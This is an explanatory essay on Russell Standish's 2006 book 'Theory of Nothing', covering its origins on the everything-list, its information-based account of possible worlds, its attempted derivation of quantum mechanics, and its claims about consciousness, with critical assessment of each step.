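# Russell Standish's "Theory of Nothing" (2006): its argument, structure and reception

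## The book, its origin and its claim that everything amounts to nothing

In his 2006 book *Theory of Nothing*, the Australian computational scientist Russell Standish assumes that all possible worlds exist and that the reality an observer sees must be compatible with that observer's existence within it. From these assumptions he tries to work out why nature follows simple laws, why the laws take the form of quantum mechanics, and what conscious minds must be like. The publisher's description compares the possible worlds to an infinite library whose contents, taken as a whole, carry no information and are therefore "Nothing".

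The book has ten chapters and four appendices. Standish first sets out his ideas about information and possible descriptions, then applies them to physics, evolution and the mind. He leaves the question of who or what reads the descriptions until chapter 9, though it bears on everything before it.

### Standish and the everything-list

Standish's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a first degree in physics and mathematics from the University of Western Australia and a doctorate from the Australian National University on nonequilibrium statistical mechanics, the physics of large collections of particles that have not settled into balance. From 1997 to 2005 he directed the supercomputing support unit at the University of New South Wales. Much of his research in those years was on artificial life, including Tierra, a simulated world in which self-copying computer programs mutate and compete. His website,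 *Russell Standish*, lists his interests as complex systems and "ontological theories of everything".

A near miss on a bicycle in 1995 eventually led Standish to write the book, and most of its material came from an email discussion group. On 15 January 1998, while discussing a paper by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber on an existing mailing list, the programmer Wei Dai noted that Schmidhuber and the physicist Max Tegmark had published similar and complementary ideas without citing each other (Dai 1998, *Re: algorithmic complexity of God*). Less than four hours later, Dai announced the everything-list, a new list for people interested in the idea that all possible universes exist. To start the discussion, Dai asked what the set of all possible universes is, what probabilities we should assign to the universe we are in, and why we believe that the future is more random than the past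 (Dai 1998, *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list*). The suggested reading was Schmidhuber's paper, Tegmark's, and one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the doomsday argument, which tries to estimate humanity's future from one's own place in the sequence of births. The group is now on Google Groups, where *Everything List* showed more than 5,800 conversations in January 2026.

*Theory of Nothing* grew out of a short paper, *Why Occam's Razor*, which Standish posted in January 2000 and *Foundations of Physics Letters* published in 2004. The book extends that paper and also summarizes the list's discussions for newcomers, who struggled to follow them because they were technical and kept referring to earlier ones. Nobody had found the time to write such a summary before. BookSurge, a print-on-demand company that Amazon had bought the year before, published the 264-page paperback on 15 May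 2006. Standish also gives the text away as a PDF, and Lennart Nilsson has translated it into Swedish. Print-on-demand companies do not send manuscripts to referees, so only the part of the argument in the journal paper was peer reviewed. The paper is also often more exact than the book.

### How an observer turns data into information

The basic object in the book is a description, an infinite string of symbols that specifies a possible world. The symbols can be 0s and 1s, since any finite alphabet can be encoded with those two. Standish calls the set of all descriptions the Plenitude, or the Everything.

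A string is only data until an observer attaches a meaning to it, which makes it information. An observer who recognises a lion takes in a few features and ignores the exact position of each hair, so an enormous number of slightly different scenes all count as "lion". The observer map is the rule by which an observer gives many descriptions the same meaning. In *Why Occam's Razor*, Standish writes it as a function that takes an infinite string and returns a whole number representing a meaning. The observer reads the string one symbol at a time and must reach a meaning after finitely many symbols, and the rest are "don't care" bits.

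Complexity, in this scheme, is the information in a meaning. Take strings of length L, of which there are 2^L, and suppose that w of them share a meaning. Then the complexity of that meaning is

C = L − log₂(w).

The logarithm measures, in symbols, how much of the string the meaning leaves free, and the formula subtracts this from the string's length, L. With L = 10 there are 1,024 strings. If the first three symbols fix a meaning, the other seven can be anything, so w = 2^7 = 128 and C = 10 − 7 = 3 bits. A meaning that belongs to only one string has w = 1 and C = 10. If an observer gives all 1,024 strings the same meaning, w = 1,024 and C = 0.

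The shared strings need not agree on particular positions. An observer with poor eyesight might count any string with at least eight 1s as "white". There are 56 such strings (45 with eight 1s, 10 with nine and 1 with ten), which gives a complexity of about 4.2 bits. An observer with sharper eyes who could tell all 56 apart would find 10 bits in each. Complexity therefore depends on both the string and the observer.

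For infinite strings, L and w are both infinite and the subtraction makes no sense, but the fraction w/2^L is still meaningful. For example, one eighth of all strings begin with a given three symbols, however long the strings are. This fraction is an example of a measure, the weight given to a set of descriptions. Standish computes probabilities from this measure. Complexity is minus the base-2 logarithm of the measure, so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. Standish's paper defines complexity directly this way.

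An observer moment is an observer's state of knowledge at one step or, equivalently, the set of descriptions compatible with that knowledge. In the ten-symbol example, someone who has read only 101 is at an observer moment of 128 strings. Reading one more symbol cuts the set to 64 strings and raises the complexity to 4 bits.

Two principles connect these weights to what an observer should expect to see. One is the anthropic principle, which requires observed reality to be consistent with the observer's existence within it. Standish admits that this is "by no means a trivial assumption", because a person living in a virtual reality might see a world whose laws did not allow that person to exist. In a later chapter, *Concept and Definition of Complexity* (2008), Standish uses the principle to set a minimum complexity for observed worlds. A rule that favours simple worlds would by itself favour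 the simplest, but the anthropic principle excludes those too simple to support intelligent life.

The other principle is Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, the rule that observers should reason as if they had been drawn at random from the set of all observers. *Why Occam's Razor* has a looser version, in which we should expect to be in one of the universes with the greatest measure among those that satisfy the anthropic principle. The two versions can lead to different conclusions. If a universe with a large measure contains few observers and one with a small measure contains a great many, a random draw among observers need not favour the universe with the larger measure.

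### From "no constraints" to "Nothing"

Standish illustrates the zero in the formula with Jorge Luis Borges's story *The Library of Babel*. Borges imagined a library holding every possible book of 410 pages, with 40 lines to a page, about 80 characters to a line and an alphabet of 25 symbols. Each book has 1,312,000 characters, so the library holds 25^1,312,000 books. It contains the true history of the future, a refutation of that history, and every misprinted version of both. Picking out one book takes about 6.1 million bits, exactly as many as writing it out. A catalogue would not help, because a unique shelf mark would on average be as long as the book. The whole library, however, can be specified in one sentence, and by Standish's formula it has no complexity, because a reader told only that a book is somewhere in the library has learned nothing about the book.

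The Plenitude is the same thing with infinite volumes. Describing one particular world requires fixing symbols, and each fixed symbol is a constraint that adds information. With fewer constraints, more strings qualify. With none, every string qualifies, so the measure is 1 and the complexity is 0. Standish then goes further and equates a thing that has zero information with Nothing. *Why Occam's Razor* calls the set of all descriptions "ontologically equivalent to Nothing".

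The title's other meaning concerns prediction. The more a theory includes, the less it predicts without extra assumptions, and a theory that includes every possibility predicts nothing in particular. Standish accepts this and says that the book's predictions come from its second assumption, about observers.

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, turned the point about prediction into an objection. In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, Hutter (2009) considered the string formed by writing the whole numbers in order in binary (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on). Every finite pattern of 0s and 1s appears somewhere in it. If a finite string of bits can encode the history of our universe, this string contains that history, and in that sense it is a perfect theory of everything. To predict anything from it, though, we would have to know where in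 the string we are, and stating that position takes as many bits as writing out the universe. Hutter called such a model "rather a theory of nothing than a theory of everything". Hutter's remedy is to treat a theory as complete only when it includes instructions for locating the observer, and to count the length of those instructions against the theory.

In Hutter's accounting of the ten-symbol case, the theory "all strings exist" takes 0 bits and the address of our own string takes 10, the same total as describing the string with no theory. Standish's partial answer is that an observer never needs the full address. Knowing three bits narrows the possibilities to 128 strings, and the measure gives the weight of each possible continuation. But if all ten-symbol strings have equal weight, the fourth symbol is a 0 in half of the 128 strings and a 1 in the other half, so the measure alone provides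 no forecast. Any forecast has to come from the observer map, the way the observer groups strings into meanings. Hutter's objection therefore succeeds against the bare Plenitude, and the book's whole argument depends on that map.

### Rival versions of everything

Standish was choosing among several existing proposals about what "everything" includes. Tegmark had proposed that every self-consistent mathematical structure exists physically. In *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?*, Tegmark answered the objection that this is extravagant with much the same argument that Standish later used: a whole set is often simpler than one of its members. A short program can list all the whole numbers, while most individual large numbers take many digits to state. Tegmark concluded that the set of all mathematical structures has "virtually no algorithmic complexity at all",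 and that information appears only to a creature inside one structure.

Schmidhuber supposed that a "Great Programmer" runs every program for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and that our universe is the output of one of these programs. The machine need not be a physical object, and the choice of machine matters little, because a program for one will run on another if a translating program precedes it.

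Standish argued that these two collections are closely related. A mathematical structure of the usual kind consists of axioms and rules of inference. A program can apply the rules to the axioms and print every theorem, so each of Tegmark's structures corresponds to one of Schmidhuber's programs. Schmidhuber's collection is itself a well-defined mathematical structure, so it is one item in Tegmark's collection. Standish notes in passing that the first half of this argument covers only mathematics whose theorems a machine can list.

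The Belgian logician Bruno Marchal, a regular contributor to the everything-list, assumed less than either, starting from only the truths of elementary arithmetic. A claim about what a program does at a given step can be translated into a claim about whole numbers, so Marchal holds that anyone who thinks arithmetic is true independently of human minds has already accepted that every computation exists. Unlike Standish's claim about zero information, Marchal's argument also requires computationalism, the view that a conscious mind is equivalent to some computer program.

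The Plenitude differs from Schmidhuber's original collection in size and in weighting. Schmidhuber's has only as many finite programs as there are whole numbers, while the Plenitude has as many infinite strings as there are real numbers. No procedure can list all these strings, though one can list all their finite beginnings. Schmidhuber's weights come from the machine, which produces worlds with short programs more often. Standish gives all strings equal weight, and his theory does not rest on a machine. He grants that a Great Programmer is no harder to accept than a final set of equations for physics, but he sees it as an advantage that his theory needs neither and derives its preference for simple worlds from the limits of the observer.

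### Whether zero information is nothing

Despite its title, the book does not answer Leibniz's question of why there is something rather than nothing, because its formula measures complexity by how far a meaning narrows down a set that already exists. Standish gets exactly zero for the whole set because he measures it against itself, which narrows nothing down. By the same arithmetic, the statement "one of the six faces came up" carries no information about a die roll, yet the die still exists. Tegmark's phrase "virtually no" complexity is more cautious because it refers to the length of a program that generates the set, and even a short program has some length.

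The difficulty is clearer with the empty set. A meaning that no string carries has w = 0, and the logarithm of 0 has no finite value. Complexity grows as w shrinks, so the empty set, if it belongs on this scale at all, belongs at the opposite end from the Plenitude. Standish could reply that C applies to meanings, and that the absence of every description is not a meaning. That seems right, but then the formula doesn't apply to absence, which is what Leibniz was asking about.

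In *The Riddle of Existence* (1997), the philosopher David Pearce suggested that reality might add up to zero, as conserved physical quantities seem to cancel out over the whole universe, and conceded that it was hard to think of an experimental test. His proposal has a similar problem to Standish's, because a sum of zero, like Standish's lack of specification, is a property of something that exists.

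Schmidhuber has a mechanism for generating universes, but Standish acknowledges in *Why Occam's Razor*, "I merely assume the pre-existence of all possible descriptions". The assumption does answer a different question, why this world exists and not some other. A theory with one universe has to take its particular laws and constants as given, while a theory with all possible universes has no selection to justify. Tegmark and Schmidhuber can give much the same answer, which is an attraction of the whole family of theories.

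### What comes in from outside

The Plenitude has a good deal of definite content, even though assuming it adds no information. For example, it is a set of strings, each made of separate symbols in a fixed order. Mathematicians work with collections far larger than the set of infinite strings, such as the set of all sets of real numbers, and most members of that collection cannot be given a string of their own. Standish can reply that no observer could tell such things apart, since observers read only finitely many symbols. This defence is reasonable, but it limits "everything" to what could matter to an observer.

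The equal weighting is harder to defend. It can't just mean that no infinite string is likelier than another, because every particular infinite sequence of coin tosses has probability zero whether the coin is fair or biased. It has to mean that all beginnings of the same length have the same weight, and that depends on the alphabet. Suppose the symbols are a, b and c. With equal weights, a third of all strings begin with a. The same strings can be translated into binary by writing a as 0, b as 10 and c as 11. Every infinite string in one alphabet corresponds to exactly one in the other, but half of the binary strings begin with 0. The weight of "begins with a" has therefore risen from one third to one half, and its complexity has dropped from about 1.6 bits to 1. Standish's natural reply is that somebody would have to specify any unequal weighting, which would add information, but the translation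 shows that an equal weighting has to be specified too.

One of Standish's results softens this. If the observer is itself a universal machine, Standish's measure of complexity agrees with the standard one, the length of the shortest program that produces a string, up to a constant that does not grow with the string. The choice between two such machines then makes little difference for long strings. But the result assumes that the observer is a universal machine, so it does not explain the observer or where the observer map comes from if there is nothing but strings.

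Standish answers this in section 9.3 by arguing that the observer is part of the Plenitude. Some descriptions are of a world that contains an observer, and a description that can observe itself needs no outside interpreter. He compares such a description to a compiler, the program that translates the code programmers write into instructions a computer can execute. Many compilers are written in the language they translate, and such a compiler can take its own source code and produce a working copy of itself. Nothing outside this loop is needed to give the source code its meaning.

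The analogy shows that self-interpretation involves no contradiction. A theorem that Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 supports this, since it implies that in any ordinary programming language one can write programs that obtain and use their own complete text. But the theorem applies only once a language is given, and compilers have the same limitation. Somebody had to translate the first compiler for a new language by some other means, and a processor has to execute every compiler since. Compiling a compiler with itself also doesn't settle what its source code means. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described in a 1984 lecture how to build a compiler with a hidden back door that appears nowhere in its source. When this compiler compiles the clean source, it produces another compiler with the back door, while a compiler without the back door produces one without it from the same source.

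A string in the Plenitude is like that source code. Read one way, it describes an observer who reads it that same way, but read another way, it is noise. Standish might accept both readings and say that the observer exists relative to the first and nobody exists relative to the second. That position is consistent, but it makes the ways of reading part of what exists, alongside the strings. The formula assigns weights to strings but not to ways of reading them, so a theory that counts observers by measure would need a further rule to weight the readings.

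## Why the world looks orderly and quantum mechanical

Standish gives every infinite string the same weight, so the next symbol an observer reads is as likely to be a 0 as a 1, however orderly the earlier ones were. Yet the world we observe stays orderly. The philosopher John Leslie argued in *Universes* (1989) that such order counts against any theory in which all possible worlds exist. For each world that stays lawful, there seem to be vastly more that match it until today and then stop being lawful, so predictions based on the past ought to fail. Leslie called this the failure of induction, and members of the everything-list call it the White Rabbit problem, after the rabbit in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Standish answers it in chapter 4 with an account of observers, which he uses again in chapter 7 to derive much of quantum mechanics.

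### Why simple worlds weigh more

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest theory that fits the facts. Standish turns it into a theorem about the weight of a meaning s:

P(s) = Σ 2^(−|p|).

Here p is a beginning of a string that leads the observer to s, |p| is the number of symbols in that beginning, and the sum runs over all such beginnings. A meaning with a single 10-symbol beginning has a weight of 1 in 1,024, and one with a single 30-symbol beginning has a weight of about 1 in 1.07 billion. The first weight is 2^20 times as large, so an observer should expect the first meaning about a million times as often. Standish concludes that we should find ourselves in one of the simplest worlds that can support observers, and that this is why scientists do well by looking for simple laws.

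However, the theorem compares only two individual meanings, and complex meanings can be far more numerous than simple ones. Suppose that 512 of the 1,024 possible 10-symbol beginnings each fix a meaning, and that after any of the other 512 the observer has to read 20 more symbols to fix one. There are then 512 simple meanings and about 537 million complex ones. Each complex meaning has about a millionth of the weight of a simple one, but together the complex meanings have half the total weight. If most of them are worlds in which the laws break down, the observer has little reason to expect order.

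### Ignoring the noise

Alastair Malcolm (spelled "Alistair" in the book), a member of the everything-list, raised this worry in July 1999. Malcolm pointed to worlds with deviations that nobody sees, such as rabbits under the floorboards or in the Andromeda galaxy. Each of these worlds needs a longer string than ours does, but there are so many of them that they might dominate.

Standish had suggested on Dai's list on 14 July that all strings are infinite and that their later symbols are "don't care" bits. This changes the count, because a world with an unseen rabbit has the same meaning for the observer as a world without one, and so adds to the weight of the lawful world. The two men worked out the solution together that month.

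The rabbits that an observer would notice still need explaining. Standish argues that evolution has made us classify things quickly and tolerate errors. An animal has to tell a lion from a lion-shaped rock in time to run, and it can't if every stray detail changes its judgment. Random data therefore looks like noise to us. We would see a miracle only if the random symbols happened to describe something specific. For air to form a fire-breathing dragon, Standish estimates, they would have to specify the states of some 10^30 molecules. Even at one symbol per molecule, the chance is 1 in 2^(10^30).

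Another message to Dai's list contained the objection that an infinite string has room for endless rabbits, so they should dominate in the end, however improbable each one is. Almost every infinite string does contain every finite pattern somewhere, but an observer reads only a finite stretch. The chance that a particular 100-symbol pattern starts at a given place is about 1 in 10^30, so someone who reads a billion symbols has about a 1 in 10^21 chance of meeting it.

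Malcolm later put a more modest version of the defence to Leslie directly. In *WR/Induction failure problem*, Malcolm (2000) sought only a general idea of how the numbers of indistinguishable universes vary, enough to cast serious doubt on Leslie's objection. In an October 1999 exchange with Jacques Mallah on Dai's list, Malcolm had also started the count differently, taking all possible strings of symbols and selecting those that could be read as well-formed formulae, as in Tegmark's collection of mathematical structures.

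### Does this explain order or assume it?

Tolerating errors makes an observer more likely to see order, but not by as much as Standish's argument needs. Suppose the lawful continuation of a string is twenty 0s. An observer who allows no errors will see the law hold in 1 of 1,048,576 continuations. An observer who allows up to five will see it hold in 21,700 of them, or about 2%. With 200 symbols and up to 50 errors, the chance falls below one in a trillion. Random symbols are wrong about half the time, and an observer who allowed that many errors could not distinguish a pattern from randomness.

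Standish's formal condition doesn't close the gap. He requires each connected piece of the set of strings with a given meaning to have nonzero weight. In the usual topology of infinite strings, every connected piece is a single string, which has zero weight, so no observer map meets the condition as written. If the condition means only that each meaning must have nonzero weight, then every observer who decides on a meaning after reading finitely many symbols meets it, including one who would completely misread a string if a single symbol were wrong.

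So the observer has to ignore most symbols. But people see a detailed, changing scene that keeps obeying the same laws, and the detail has to come from somewhere. Standish's dragon example contains an answer, because it compares the dragon's enormous description with a short one of the Big Bang and the laws of physics. If the observer map treats the short description as a program and computes the history from it, a million sunrises need no more symbols than one. The order therefore comes from choosing a map that computes, because a map that took in light and sound directly would need new symbols for each sunrise.

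The appeal to evolution has a similar gap. Natural selection needs reliable heredity and predators, such as lions, that behave much as their parents did. The anthropic principle can explain that order in the past, because no observers would exist without it, but it can't guarantee that the order will continue. Standish explains well why creatures adapted to a lawful world would not notice background randomness, but he largely assumes that their world will stay lawful.

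In Schmidhuber's later "speed prior", each doubling of the time needed to compute a world halves its weight. Specifying truly random events takes a lot of computation, so Schmidhuber expects apparently random ones, such as radioactive decays, to follow a short, fast program that nobody has found yet. Standish expects no such program, because he thinks randomness reflects an observer's ignorance of which continuation comes next.

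Markus Müller's *Law without law* (2020), which also starts with the observer, explains this order most directly. It postulates that universal induction, a mathematical rule that favours continuations with short programs, sets the chances of what an observer sees next. After a thousand 0s, Standish's equal weighting still gives the next 0 a chance of one half, while universal induction makes it close to certain. From this postulate Müller proves that observers will, in the long run, seem to live in an external world with simple, computable, probabilistic laws. But the proof assumes the preference for regularity that Standish tries to derive from equal weights. The theorem also doesn't single out quantum mechanics, since casino games follow simple, computable, probabilistic laws too.

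### Four postulates and two assumptions about observers

Textbooks commonly build quantum mechanics on four postulates:

1. The state of a system is a vector in a Hilbert space, a space in which one can add vectors, multiply them by complex numbers and measure lengths and angles.
2. A measurement gives one of a fixed set of outcomes. The probability of each is the squared size of the state's component in that outcome's direction, which is the Born rule.
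3. Between measurements the state changes according to the Schrödinger equation. An operator called the Hamiltonian, which represents the system's energy, determines how.
4. The correspondence principle gives a recipe for turning the position and momentum of classical physics into operators.

Standish claims to derive the first three. An early draft, *White Rabbits and QM* (Standish 1999), described quantum mechanics as "the most general linear theory satisfying the anthropic principle", which assumes linearity. In the later abstract, he claimed to derive the linear structure as well.

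The derivation, in appendix D, begins with two assumptions about consciousness. One, the TIME postulate, is that every observer experiences an ordered sequence of observer moments. Standish motivates it with computation, since a Turing machine needs time to separate one state from the next, but he doesn't require observers to be computers. Walton, McNamara and Toffoli start similarly in *Quantum Mechanics as Naturalized Time* (2020). They propose a mathematical counterpart to the passage of time and argue that it restricts the physics an observer might see.

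The PROJECTION postulate is that an observation divides the possibilities into discrete outcomes, one of which the observer then experiences. Every outcome has an observer who sees it. None of them can tell beforehand which they will be, so the result seems random to each. Standish writes ψ for the observer moment before the observation, ψₐ for the part of it in which outcome a occurs, and μₐ for the weight of that part. The weights add up to 1.

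An ordinary die satisfies both postulates, because rolls come in order and each roll selects one of six outcomes. So something later in the derivation must distinguish quantum mechanics from dice.

### From sets to vectors

Standish next defines addition. If ψₐ is the part of the observer moment with outcome a, and ψ_b the part with outcome b, then ψₐ + ψ_b is the part with either outcome. When the outcomes are mutually exclusive, the probability of ψₐ + ψ_b is the sum of their probabilities, by the standard axioms of probability.

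He then assumes that the same rule holds even when the outcomes overlap or are identical. If an outcome has a probability of 0.6, the set "this outcome or this outcome" is the original outcome, so its probability is also 0.6. Under Standish's extended rule, adding the outcome to itself gives a new object with a "probability" of 1.2. He accepts that such objects are not possible observations and calls them "nonphysical" states. With them, he can multiply outcomes by whole numbers and, once he has admitted other kinds of number, treat outcomes as vectors.

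A member of the everything-list objected in 2017 that Standish had written "or" as a plus sign and so assumed the linearity he set out to prove. Standish replied that the symbol was only a definition, that any other would do, and that ordinary addition emerges at the end. He is right about the notation, but the objector also asked what turns an unstructured set of possibilities into a vector space. The extended rule does this, and it is an extra assumption. One can form "twice a six minus three times a four" for a die in the same way. The result is a valid vector that makes no difference to how dice behave. In quantum mechanics, however, sums of states are physical states, and experimenters can prepare them and see interference.

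### Why complex numbers?

Interference requires contributions that can cancel, so the derivation depends on negative and complex coefficients. Standish interprets a coefficient as the measure of observers who choose a particular way of dividing the possibilities. He says that the most general measures are complex and that we should expect to see the most general mathematical structure compatible with our existence.

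A negative measure of observers, such as −1, is harder to understand than a positive one. Standish illustrates it with an electron's spin, which can point up (+) or down (−) along a vertical axis. The states |+⟩ + |−⟩ and |+⟩ − |−⟩ give the same odds for a vertical measurement but opposite results for a horizontal one. He suggests that the minus sign corresponds to observers who choose the horizontal measurement. The example is correct physics, but it assumes superpositions and incompatible measurements, neither of which he has derived by that point. In Standish's own equations, selecting A and then B always has the same effect as selecting B and then A. This holds for dice, but for spins the order can matter.

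The book is also wrong to call the complex numbers the most general field, a field being a number system with the usual rules for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. Larger fields exist, such as the fractions whose top and bottom are polynomials with complex coefficients. Measures can also take values in spaces of many dimensions. Quantum theory does not need complex numbers to produce interference, either. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out in *Why are amplitudes complex?* that versions based on the real numbers or on the quaternions, a four-part extension of the complex numbers, have it too.

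There are better reasons for choosing complex numbers, including a counting argument. Describing a two-level system such as a spin takes 3 numbers in real quantum theory, 4 in complex and 6 in quaternionic, counting overall normalisation as one of them. If measurements on each part of a pair are just enough to determine the pair's state, describing the pair should take 9, 16 or 36 numbers. It actually takes 10, 16 and 28, so only the complex theory fits. Lucien Hardy's derivation of quantum theory from five axioms, published online in 2001, uses this kind of counting. One of his axioms requires a continuous, reversible path between any two pure states. Without the word "continuous", classical probability theory would satisfy all five axioms. Standish's derivation has no axiom that separates quantum theory from classical probability theory in this way.

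### The Born rule

Standish needs lengths and angles to turn his vectors into a Hilbert space. He gets them by defining an inner product, which multiplies two vectors to give a number. Under this definition, the squared length of ψₐ is the probability of a, so the Born rule follows immediately.

If two outcomes have probabilities 0.36 and 0.64, the squared length of ψₐ is by definition 0.36, so its length is 0.6. Rescaling ψₐ to length 1 and taking the component of ψ in that direction gives 0.6 again, and squaring this gives the original 0.36. The calculation works for any pair of probabilities, whether they describe a spin or a biased coin.

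The Born rule goes further than this because it also gives probabilities for other measurements of the same state. Suppose the components are 0.6 and 0.8, and a second measurement has two outcomes that combine a and b equally, one with a plus sign and one with a minus. The rule gives (0.6 + 0.8)²/2 = 0.98 for the plus outcome and 0.02 for the minus outcome. Changing 0.8 to −0.8 swaps these probabilities but leaves those of the first measurement at 0.36 and 0.64. The probabilities that Standish starts with are the same in both cases, so they can't determine those of the second measurement. His two rules also conflict for coefficients other than 0 and 1. Doubling a state doubles its weight under the addition rule but quadruples its squared length.

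Gleason's theorem would be a sounder way to finish. Andrew Gleason proved in 1957 that in a Hilbert space of three or more dimensions, the Born rule is the only consistent way to assign probabilities to outcomes if the probability of each doesn't depend on what else one measures with it, a condition called noncontextuality. Randall's doctoral thesis (2014), which outlines a derivation of the quantum postulates from an algorithmic theory, relies on Gleason's proof and argues that noncontextuality is harmless there. Standish could do the same, but he would first need the Hilbert space and its incompatible measurements.

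In 2005, Marchal doubted on the list that the construction gives a Hilbert space, because such a space must be complete: if the vectors in a sequence get arbitrarily close to one another, the sequence must have a limit in the space. Standish pointed to his use of the sixth probability axiom, which concerns shrinking sets of outcomes. His proof covers sequences built from such sets but not every sequence of combinations. This gap is minor because mathematicians routinely add the missing limits, and no limits are missing when there are finitely many outcomes.

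### How the state changes

For the Schrödinger equation, Standish writes the rate of change of the state as some function of the state:

dψ/dt = H(ψ).

Standish assumes that observation doesn't alter the physics, so each part ψₐ obeys the same law as the whole. The change in the whole must then equal the sum of the changes in its parts, which makes H linear. The total probability must also stay at 1, so H has to preserve the length of ψ. These two conditions make H equal to i times a Hermitian operator, the kind that quantum mechanics uses for measurable quantities. The equation for how ψ changes then has the form of the Schrödinger equation.

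The last step is mathematically valid if the squared length of ψ is the total probability and the inner product stays fixed while ψ changes. The second condition needs an argument, since Standish defined the inner product from the probabilities of ψ itself. The first is needed because a theory gets Schrödinger's form only if it already represents probabilities as squared lengths. If a machine turns a die at random, with fixed chances of moving from each face to another, the probabilities also change linearly and always add up to 1, but the equation contains no i.

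Work by the physicist Steven Weinberg gives Standish some support for linearity. In 1989 Weinberg tried to build a nonlinear version of quantum mechanics and had great difficulty making it respect causality. If observers need causality, as Standish thinks likely, the anthropic principle may favour linear laws. But Weinberg was modifying a theory that was already quantum mechanical, so his work can't replace the earlier steps in the argument.

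The derivation also assumes continuous time. When Marchal questioned this in the 2005 exchange, Standish agreed that the assumption was arbitrary and deserved suspicion, and said he made it only to connect with standard quantum mechanics. His paper mentions discrete time as an alternative. He also described the aim of the derivation more modestly, as making explicit what one has to assume for quantum mechanics to work as it does.

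### The physics still missing

Even if every step held, the result would be a framework with no particular physics in it. Hydrogen atoms and laser beams both obey the Schrödinger equation but have different Hamiltonians. Standish doesn't derive any Hamiltonian, so his framework includes no particles or forces.

He doesn't derive the correspondence principle either, which replaces momentum with −iħ d/dx, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and d/dx is the rate of change with position. The book borrows an argument for it from the physicist Victor Stenger, who held that the laws of physics should not depend on anyone's point of view. Gauge invariance extends this principle to the arbitrary choices physicists make in describing a state. If the laws are the same wherever one puts the origin of the coordinates, there must be an operator that shifts a state from one place to another, and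 it has the form of the momentum operator. The argument is standard and strong, but it only works if there is a space to shift things in, and a set of strings doesn't have one.

The book is more tentative about space and relativity. Tegmark developed a well-known anthropic argument for three dimensions of space. With more than three, atoms and planetary orbits would be unstable, and with fewer, there may be too little room for complex creatures. With more than one dimension of time, observers could not predict anything. In 2005 Standish found Tegmark's case for a single time dimension unpersuasive, because it relies on a particular type of differential equation and so assumes more physics than he wanted to. He admitted he had no good answer of his own. Stenger's approach extends to special relativity, since a change of velocity is another change of point of view and works like a rotation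 in four-dimensional spacetime, but it assumes the geometry of that spacetime.

### Two other derivations

The physicist Roy Frieden began with Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can pin down an unknown quantity such as a particle's position. If q(x)² is the probability of finding the particle at x, the Fisher information is

I = 4 ∫ (dq/dx)² dx.

This has the same form as the kinetic energy in quantum mechanics. Frieden's rule is that physical laws make the difference between I and a second quantity, J, stationary, so that small changes in q don't alter it. J represents the information contained in the thing observed. With a suitable J, the rule produces the Schrödinger equation for a particle of fixed energy, including the kinetic term that Standish has to borrow. But Frieden needs a different J for each law, and the forces enter through the choice of J. He also assumes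 that space is continuous and that probabilities are squares.

Marchal used modal logic, the logic of "necessarily" and "possibly". He read "necessarily p" as "this machine can prove p" and studied what a machine can prove about itself. To represent a prediction that is certain, he added the condition that the machine is consistent, which in this logic guarantees at least one possible continuation. When he restricted p to statements that a computer could confirm by searching, the result resembled quantum logic, the rules for combining yes-or-no statements about quantum measurements. Marchal assumed far less mathematics than Standish, who needs set theory, probability axioms and continuous time, but his result is also more limited, because a logic of this kind doesn't by itself provide the complex numbers or the probabilities of quantum mechanics.

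## What the book infers about consciousness, evolution and free will

In his arguments about order and quantum mechanics, Standish says little about observers except that they read strings and group them into meanings. He also reasons in the other direction, from what we observe to what observers must be like. He concludes that observers are self-aware, that ants are not observers, and that creativity and free will depend on chance.

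### The Occam catastrophe

The theorem in chapter 4 gives simpler worlds greater weight, and the simplest world is an empty one. If an observer needs one symbol to settle on "nothing here" and 1,000 symbols to settle on a world with stars and animals, the empty world has 2^999 times the weight, or about 10^300. Observers should therefore expect to see nothing, a result Standish calls the Occam catastrophe.

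In Standish's scheme, the observer map is separate from the string it reads, so a complicated observer could read a blank string and see an empty world, much as a person could wear a headset that shows only darkness. Standish connects the observer to the observed world through self-awareness. If consciousness requires self-awareness, he argues, conscious observers must find themselves in the world they observe, and that world must contain a body complex enough to do the observing. Specifying a human brain directly would take roughly 10^14 symbols, one for each connection. A short set of laws under which brains can evolve has a far greater weight, so observers should expect simple laws and a long history.

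Standish has a separate reason to think that consciousness requires self-awareness. He argued on Dai's list in March 2008 that a physical process counts as information processing only if some observer interprets it as symbols. Whether something is conscious can't depend on an outsider's interpretation, so a conscious process has to interpret itself, like the compiler in chapter 9 that translates its own source code.

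But that argument doesn't establish that there must be a body. A person floating in a dark, silent tank is aware of having thoughts without seeing anything that could think them. In the same exchange, a list member named Jason pointed to people who report "ego death", in which they lose the sense of self but stay conscious. Standish replied that consciousness requires only the capacity for self-awareness, not its constant use. This deals with Jason's example but weakens the answer to the catastrophe, because by the theorem most observers who never used that capacity would spend their lives looking at an empty world.

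So the step from self-awareness to a body is an extra assumption, with nearly the same content as the anthropic principle it is meant to explain. The evidence for it comes from ordinary experience, since we see our bodies and brain injuries change the mind. In *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (2016), Standish also defends the anthropic principle by appealing to observation. The catastrophe does show that the principle is not a truism in his theory, because the theory makes a false prediction without it.

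### Ants and the size of conscious animals

Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues estimated in 2022 that about 20 quadrillion ants are alive, or 2.5 million for each person. If ants are conscious, a random draw from ants and people would almost certainly pick an ant. Our being human is therefore evidence, under the self-sampling assumption, that ants are not conscious.

In this form the argument fails, because an Australian could use it to conclude that Chinese people are not conscious. The mistake is to compare one small group with one large group and ignore all the other small ones. In a world with one country of a billion people and 100 countries of 10 million, the large country has 100 times the population of any other. Yet half of all people live in small countries, so nobody should be surprised to come from one. Comparing species has the same flaw. It also depends on how biologists draw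 the boundaries, since "ants" are a family of more than 14,000 named species and humans are a single species.

Standish therefore sorts animals by body mass, which doesn't depend on anyone's system of names. If, for example, the density of animals falls with mass as m^−1.75, the number in a tenfold range of mass, such as 1 to 10 grams, falls as m^−0.75. Each range then holds about 18% as many animals as the range below it. A 70-kilogram person is about 14 million times as heavy as a 5-milligram ant. On this curve, only about 1 in 230,000 of the animals at least as heavy as the ant are at least as heavy as the person.

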